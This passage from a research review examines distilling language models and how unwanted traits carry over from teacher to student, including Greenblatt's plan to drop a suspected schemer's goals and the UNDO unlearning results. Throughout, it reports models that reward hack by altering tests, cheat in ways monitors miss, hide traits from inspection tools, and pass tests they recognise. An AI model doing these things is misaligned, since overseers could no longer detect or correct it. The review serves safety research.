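|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, malicious answers | 29.5% | 6.4% | None |
| Qwen, owl | 30.7% | 1.7% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen, whale | 48.1% | 0.3% | −0.1 points |
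| Qwen, dog | 28.9% | 13.6% | −0.1 points |
| Llama, owl | 17.8% | 0.6% | −4.3 points |

The original Qwen model already named the dog 10.3 per cent of the time, so the limit removed most of the increase there too. For Qwen's malicious answers, a general KL penalty worked as well as the limit only when it lowered accuracy by about 12 points. Yanagisawa and colleagues' penalty lowered accuracy much less on average, perhaps because they relaxed it during training.

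Like the corridor, *inoculation prompting* works only for a trait that engineers can name in advance. During training, engineers instruct the student to have the unwanted trait, for example by telling it that it loves owls, and they remove the instruction afterwards. They hope the student will link the trait to the instruction instead of making it a general habit. In Prasanna and colleagues' tests, an instruction that named the right animal greatly reduced the preference with no real loss in mathematics performance, but a general statement about loving animals did little.

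*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes an alternative called consensus decoding, for cases where engineers have several datasets for the same task and only a minority carry the trait. The method keeps the trait out of the model's answers, but the student can still learn the trait from any one dataset.

### Searching for disagreements

None of these controls deals with a student that has a goal of its own. Low average divergence can hide a rare failure, so Christiano proposed looking directly for the worst behaviour. Applied to distillation, the procedure would be:

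1. A person, another model or an automatic search produces inputs likely to separate the student from the teacher.
2. Both models respond, and engineers measure how far their probabilities differ.
3. The engineers add the inputs with the largest differences to the training data, along with the teacher's responses.
4. They train the student again and repeat the search.

This practice addresses both the bank's missing request and a rule that is too narrow. A search that began with card details could soon reach delivery addresses. The closest evidence comes from de Haan and colleagues. Their simulated agents needed far fewer questions than DAgger when the questions were about states where rival explanations disagreed.

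A search can miss a rare trigger for two reasons. First, there are too many possible inputs to try. If a student departs from its teacher only after a particular sequence of eight tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $4\times10^{37}$ possible sequences, and a search that tried a billion a second for a year would cover about one in $10^{21}$ of them. Second, the disagreement between student and teacher may not increase as the search gets closer to the trigger. Searches usually avoid trying everything by changing an input slightly and keeping the change if the disagreement grows. But if the student behaves exactly like the teacher until all eight tokens are present, seven correct tokens produce no more disagreement than none, so disagreement can't guide the search.

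A deceptively aligned student would be even harder to catch, because the trigger for its bad behavior could be convincing evidence that training is over, which testers may be unable to fake. Adding the failures they do find to the training data might also teach the student to respond to a narrower trigger, making the remaining failures harder to find.

The procedure also treats the teacher's response as correct. Dubiński and colleagues' student models only partly acquired their teachers' backdoor. A search for disagreements between student and teacher would easily find this difference, and training on it would strengthen the backdoor in the student.

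### Inspecting the student during training

Christiano also proposed letting the overseer, a person working with AI helpers, examine the student's internal workings during training and push it away from anything harmful. In principle, this could find a trigger that no test input sets off. Hubinger and colleagues had no tools good enough to do this when they wrote about learned optimisers in 2019.

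Since then, there has been some progress in detecting traits that engineers already suspect. Liu and colleagues' measure moved in the direction of the trait in Llama students that still hardly ever named the teacher's animal, so it can give engineers a warning before behaviour changes. They calculate it from the student's probabilities, not its internal activations. It isn't fully reliable, because some students moved a long way along the malicious direction but gave almost no malicious answers. Budathoki and colleagues' measure missed a change in behaviour when Llama's compliance with harmful requests more than doubled but its refusal direction hardly changed.

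Tools that don't require researchers to specify what they are looking for are less reliable. Prasanna and colleagues tried natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activations in words, on the teachers with hidden habits. They wrote the start of a confession for each model and applied the tool as the model continued it. The descriptions named the habit 32 to 41 per cent of the time for teachers trained to conceal it by one method, but only 5 to 6 per cent of the time for those trained by another. These were finished teachers with habits that researchers had planted, which should be easier to find than a goal that arose by accident in a student.

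If training penalizes a student when an inspection tool detects a harmful trait, the student can avoid the penalty by losing the trait or by representing it in a way the tool misses. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier method, BLOCK-EM, that restricted selected internal features to prevent misalignment. It worked in short training runs, but misalignment later returned, in a pattern consistent with the model using other internal routes. Engineers could use a second tool only for checking, not for training, though a trait hidden from the first tool may also be hidden from the second.

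### Testing the student afresh

Two sets of experiments show that a developer cannot safely rely on the teacher's test results for the student, even if the teacher was tested thoroughly.

Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents that mentioned it. When the statements about bears were moved from the end of each document to the start, the teachers' preference stayed about as strong, but their students acquired much less of it. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the teachers' preference and weakened the students'. Testing a teacher's preference therefore gives only a rough idea of its student's.

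Prasanna and colleagues tested 14 teachers that had been trained to deny their hidden habits. When asked directly, the teachers described those habits 22 per cent of the time. Students distilled on the teachers' answers to ordinary requests reached a peak rate of 65 per cent during training. Some students became less open as training went on, perhaps because they learned the habit first and the concealment later. Yanagisawa and colleagues also saw preferences rise and then fall during training. Engineers should therefore test saved copies from several stages, since the last one may reveal less than an earlier one.

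Passing a test is weaker evidence about a student than failing one. The rate was 18 per cent with smaller Llama students and only 7 per cent with teachers trained by the second method. A deceptively aligned student would also pass any test that it recognised as a test. The bank could then limit the damage by sending uncertain requests to the teacher, as in the schemes for asking for help, but only if it could tell which requests were uncertain.

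### The practices compared

| Practice | Failure addressed | Best evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | Sampled text omits what the teacher would sometimes do | Covered 85% of the distance to a harmful teacher, against 66% with sampled text (Askin and colleagues) | Requests missing from the data; carries more faults |
| More varied inputs | Missing situations | Varied requests passed on far more of a disposition than mathematics did (Askin and colleagues) | Situations nobody thinks to include |
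| On-policy distillation | Errors that build up in the student's own text | Task gains 1.7 to 2.1 times those of older methods (Agarwal and colleagues) | Prompts that engineers never supply; little direct evidence on fidelity |
| Different starting model | Subliminal learning | Owl preference at most 2.1%, against 7–29% with a shared model (Liu and colleagues) | Traits carried by ordinary text; a looser match |
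| Filtering | Visible faults in the data | Students still named the teacher's animal 34% of the time (Prasanna and colleagues) | Signals that no reader can see |
| Repeating fewer examples | Subliminal learning | Preference cut from 34% to 2% with mathematics preserved (Prasanna and colleagues) | Unclear how well it extends to complex traits; may fail with full probabilities |
| Early penalty on drift | Subliminal learning, trait unknown | Rise in preference cut from 3.32 to 0.85 points (Yanagisawa and colleagues) | May block wanted traits; untested on misalignment |
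| Limit on one trait direction | Subliminal learning, trait known | Malicious answers cut from 29.5% to 6.4% (Liu and colleagues) | Traits nobody has named |
| Training on disagreements | Missing requests and narrow rules | Fewer questions needed in small simulated tasks (de Haan and colleagues) | Rare triggers; faults of the teacher |
| Inspecting internals | Hidden goals and triggers | Hidden habit named 32–41% of the time in one set of teachers, 5–6% in another (Prasanna and colleagues) | Goals that arise by accident; traits that move out of view |
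| Fresh tests of the student | Differences that the teacher's tests can't show | Students described hidden habits 65% of the time, their teachers 22% (Prasanna and colleagues) | Students that recognise a test |

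## Distillation meant to leave unwanted traits behind

Sometimes developers would prefer an unfaithful copy. If they suspect that a very capable model has bad goals, they may want a student with its skills but not its goals. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes a way to make one in *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (2025):

1. Developers choose a weaker model that they trust not to have bad goals. The usual choice would be the base model from which they made the suspect one.
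2. They pick tasks on which the suspect model shows the skills they need.
3. The suspect model performs the tasks, and the developers remove any records in which it behaves badly.
4. They train the weaker model to imitate the records that remain.

The student is less skilled than its teacher but can have as many parameters. Greenblatt expects that copying skills learned by reinforcement learning back into the base model will take far less compute than the original training, so developers could try many versions. He is less sure about skills learned in pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. For example, he doesn't know whether distillation could reproduce the GPT-4.5 base model with a fifth of its training compute. Overall, he considers such techniques "mildly to moderately promising".

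### Why the data are easier to choose the second time

When developers first train a capable model, they have to use whatever data and tasks produce the skills, even if the training has bad side effects. Once the model exists, it can demonstrate those skills on almost any task they choose.

Greenblatt's example is a model that learned to reward hack, which means earning a reward without doing the task properly. A programming model might do this by changing the tests that check its code. Suppose that developers could make the model capable only by training it on tasks where it often cheated, and that this turned it into a schemer, a model that secretly works against them. Part of this has experimental support. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes Anthropic's finding that models which learned to cheat in its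 training environments also misbehaved in unrelated ways.

The developers could then train the model to stop cheating on one set of tasks. The model might still be a schemer, but its records from those tasks would contain little cheating, and a student trained on them might never become a schemer.

Removing the cheating from the original training is harder, partly because a run that includes some cheating can still teach the model useful skills. As a made-up example, if the model cheats in 60 per cent of 100,000 runs and a filter catches 95 per cent of those, the filter discards 57,000 runs, and 7 per cent of the remaining runs still contain cheating. If the model cheats in only 1 per cent of 100,000 runs collected for distillation, the same filter discards 950 runs and misses 50, about one in 2,000 of those that remain.

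Reinforcement learning also rewards any cheating that gets past the filter, so the model learns to cheat in those ways. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports this in experiments on small models. When researchers penalised or filtered out the cheating they could detect, the models still cheated, almost entirely in ways the monitor couldn't detect. A student in distillation gets no reward for fooling the filter, so a less reliable filter may be good enough.

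### Bad examples that pass the filter

Greenblatt's plan could still fail if some bad examples are too subtle to catch. For instance, if the developers need the student to do safety research, the records might include research that the suspect model had secretly sabotaged.

Even a few examples of cheating in the training data may make a student more likely to learn to cheat later. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o4-mini as the teacher on arithmetic puzzles that a model could solve honestly or pass by altering the files. They trained the students on the 15,599 attempts that passed the test, of which about 1.2 per cent (fewer than 200) involved cheating. After distillation the students hardly ever cheated. When the researchers then rewarded them for passing the test, several began cheating within 100 training steps. One Qwen model with 7 billion parameters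 eventually cheated on 96 per cent of puzzles, although it did not learn to cheat when given the same rewards without distillation first. A Llama model of similar size almost never cheated, even after distillation.

When Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 but raised the share that cheated from 5 to 10 or 20 per cent, students began cheating sooner. This suggests that the cheating examples contributed to the behaviour, although training on o4-mini's answers could have changed the students in other ways too. The filter was crude. It checked only whether an attempt passed the test, and a filter that checked the arithmetic would have caught every case. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about subtle sabotage, but it does show that a student can appear free of an unwanted trait after distillation and then show it when training continues.

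An experiment in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* used a much stricter filter. Researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass every test on some programming problems, even tests that were wrong, and it cheated 28 per cent of the time. They kept 146 honest solutions, checked them partly by hand, and trained the same model on them without the instruction. The model then cheated more often than it had before training. When the researchers left the instruction in during training, it cheated less.

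The final answers were honest, but half of the written reasoning mentioned the test cases and about a third stated an intention to pass them. Probably the model learned to think about passing tests, and this mattered more than the honest answers. The same solutions made GPT-4o cheat more, but they made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheat less. Greenblatt's student is meant to start without the unwanted trait, so it has more in common with the models that got worse. Developers might avoid the problem by removing the reasoning from the records, but the researchers didn't test this, and the reasoning may be what teaches the skill.

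Greenblatt suggests another way to find subtle sabotage. During training, the student may come to understand what is wrong with a record before it becomes a schemer. Developers could question it at that point and remove the records it identifies.

### Outputs that reveal the teacher's structure

The plan could also fail even if every record is harmless. A model's exact outputs contain a great deal of information about it, so training on them might rebuild the same internal structure in the student, including the bad goal. Subliminal learning shows that simple traits can pass to a student this way.

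*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) gives an example closer to a goal. After filtering, the unsafe teachers' records contained less drastic actions than the original model's, so a student that copied those actions should have become more cautious. Unsafe behaviour transferred anyway. The paper suggests that the text may contain no particular signal to find. Distillation moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, and models with similar weights may share behaviours that never appear in the text.

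A better filter can't keep unwanted traits out of the student, because there is no bad record to remove. Developers could give the student less information about its teacher by starting from an unrelated model, rewording the records or using fewer of them. But the student needs enough information to learn the teacher's skills, and Greenblatt expects that learning them could take a huge number of records.

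More speculatively, Greenblatt hopes the student will act as a different agent on each run instead of becoming one consistent schemer. This could happen if it learns to predict a range of agents that would all have behaved like the teacher on the chosen tasks. Some of these agents would be bad at hiding. If 5 per cent of them gave themselves away, developers would have a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one in 100 runs. But Greenblatt accepts that the student might copy the teacher so exactly that it also reproduces the teacher's one rare, well-chosen betrayal.

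If the student is only predicting what a schemer would do, developers could train it to imitate people or weaker models they trust, then use a little reinforcement learning to bring back its skills. Askin and colleagues provide some support for the first step, since they restored misaligned students with a well-behaved teacher. But the reinforcement learning is risky, as the relapse in *Countdown-Code* shows, and Greenblatt says it might bring the scheming back.

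### When training favours the same goal again

Distillation might also leave the original cause of the bad goal in place. Perhaps any training that makes a model very capable and rewards it for appearing to perform well tends to produce a schemer. The student would then become a schemer for the same reason its teacher did, even if it learned nothing about the teacher's goal. Greenblatt calls this case "basically hopeless", especially if the result is a single consistent schemer.

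More careful filtering helps with inner misalignment only when bad records cause it. If harmless outputs reveal the teacher's structure, developers have to limit what the student learns from them, which probably makes the student less capable. If training itself favours the bad goal, even perfect records don't help, because a schemer can match them as well as a student with good goals can.

Starting from a trusted model may make it more likely that the student leaves unwanted traits behind, because gradient descent might reach the new skills before it reaches a new goal. If the student still developed a bad goal, developers could look for the cause by training two copies of the trusted model, one on the suspect teacher and one on an equally skilled teacher known to have good goals. The cause would be something in the suspect teacher's outputs if only the first copy developed a bad goal, and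 the training if both did. But this test requires a reliable way to recognise a bad goal, and a skilled teacher whose goals are known to be good.

### Distillation after unlearning

The closest experimental test removed knowledge rather than a goal. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) studied unlearning, which means removing a particular ability from a trained model while keeping the rest. Existing methods mostly hide the ability, and a few steps of further training bring it back.

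Researchers first showed that training a model to match the outputs of one without an unwanted capability doesn't necessarily remove that capability. They trained one small model on English and Korean text, and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same probabilities as the oracle in both languages, until the KL divergence between them was close to zero. When they trained it on Korean again, it recovered the language quickly. A second student, which started from random weights and learned to match the same oracle, was about as slow to learn Korean as the oracle. Before the retraining, the two students behaved almost identically but differed internally, because the first had started with weights that already encoded Korean.

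This led to a method called UNDO:

1. **Unlearn:** engineers train the model to perform badly on the unwanted material and well on everything else.
2. **Add noise:** they make a copy and damage its weights.
3. **Distil:** they train the damaged copy to match the unlearned model's outputs, usually until it recovers at least 95 per cent of that model's performance on the wanted tasks.

If $\theta$ stands for the unlearned model's weights and $N$ for random noise, the damaged weights are

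$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N$$

The copy is undamaged when $\alpha=0$ and starts from random weights when $\alpha=\beta=1$. More damage makes the ability harder to recover but lengthens the distillation.

| Method | Training data that people must label | Training needed | Resistance to relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning alone | Under 0.01% | Little | Poor |
| Unlearning, then distilling into random weights | Under 0.01% | A new model from scratch | Much better, sometimes close to retraining |
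| UNDO at its strongest | 0.01% | 60–80% of retraining | Equal to retraining |
| Retraining on filtered data | All of it | 100% | The standard for comparison |

The training figures count steps, so they leave out the compute used to run the teacher during distillation. The results held up when Lee and colleagues attacked the models with 500 steps of relearning and reported the most successful attack. The amount of damage required, set by $\alpha$, varied. A value of 0.2 noticeably slowed the relearning of Korean, but a model that had to forget multiplication and division needed at least 0.55.

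The gains were less clear on a more realistic task, removing hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking from Gemma-2-2B. UNDO slowed relearning across seven kinds of attack, but the model scored 4.88 per cent lower on a test of general knowledge, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too little, since distillation used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original training.

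### Why removing knowledge is easier than removing a goal

A student with random weights can't know Korean unless something teaches it Korean, but a goal could arise from the training itself. Knowledge is also easier than a goal to separate from other skills. A model can add without being able to multiply, but if a suspect model plans well because it is pursuing a goal, a student trained on records of its planning may learn the goal as well.

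Developers also have to know what they are removing. Lee and colleagues had examples of the unwanted ability and could measure how quickly it came back. Developers who suspect a hidden goal may have no examples of it, and a scheming model could pass their tests. Successfully removing knowledge is therefore only weak evidence that the same method would remove a goal.

*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal essay by one of the paper's authors, is more hopeful. It argues that a fresh student of a deceptive model would learn "what the teacher is pretending to be", because the student builds its structure from the teacher's outputs alone. If those outputs show only safe behaviour, the student might not learn the hidden traits.

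The argument would be strong if a deceptive teacher's outputs were exactly the same as an honest one's, because the student would turn out the same with either teacher and only the training itself could give it a bad goal. But the outputs usually differ slightly, which is why subliminal learning happens. The essay says hidden traits transfer only if teacher and student share their starting weights, but later experiments found that some transfer even when they don't. The essay presents the account as speculative.

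### A later test with a disposition

Prasanna and colleagues tested Greenblatt's idea more directly in 2026, using a preference for an animal as a stand-in for a bad goal. The suspect teacher, a Qwen model, was smaller than the trusted Llama student but better at mathematics. As described earlier, training the student repeatedly on a small set of examples passed on the skill but hardly any of the preference.

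Training on mathematics problems alone didn't pass on much of the preference, so the researchers had to add ordinary chat to the training data before they could compare remedies. This supports Greenblatt's suggestion that developers can choose tasks that teach a skill without passing on much else. However, a goal has much less room to show in an answer to a mathematics problem than it would in a long research project.

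Prasanna and colleagues would have preferred misaligned teachers, but the ones they trained had become too poor at mathematics to pass on much skill. The students may have learned only that a certain animal's name comes up often, rather than anything like a goal. The researchers didn't continue with reinforcement learning to see whether the preference returned.
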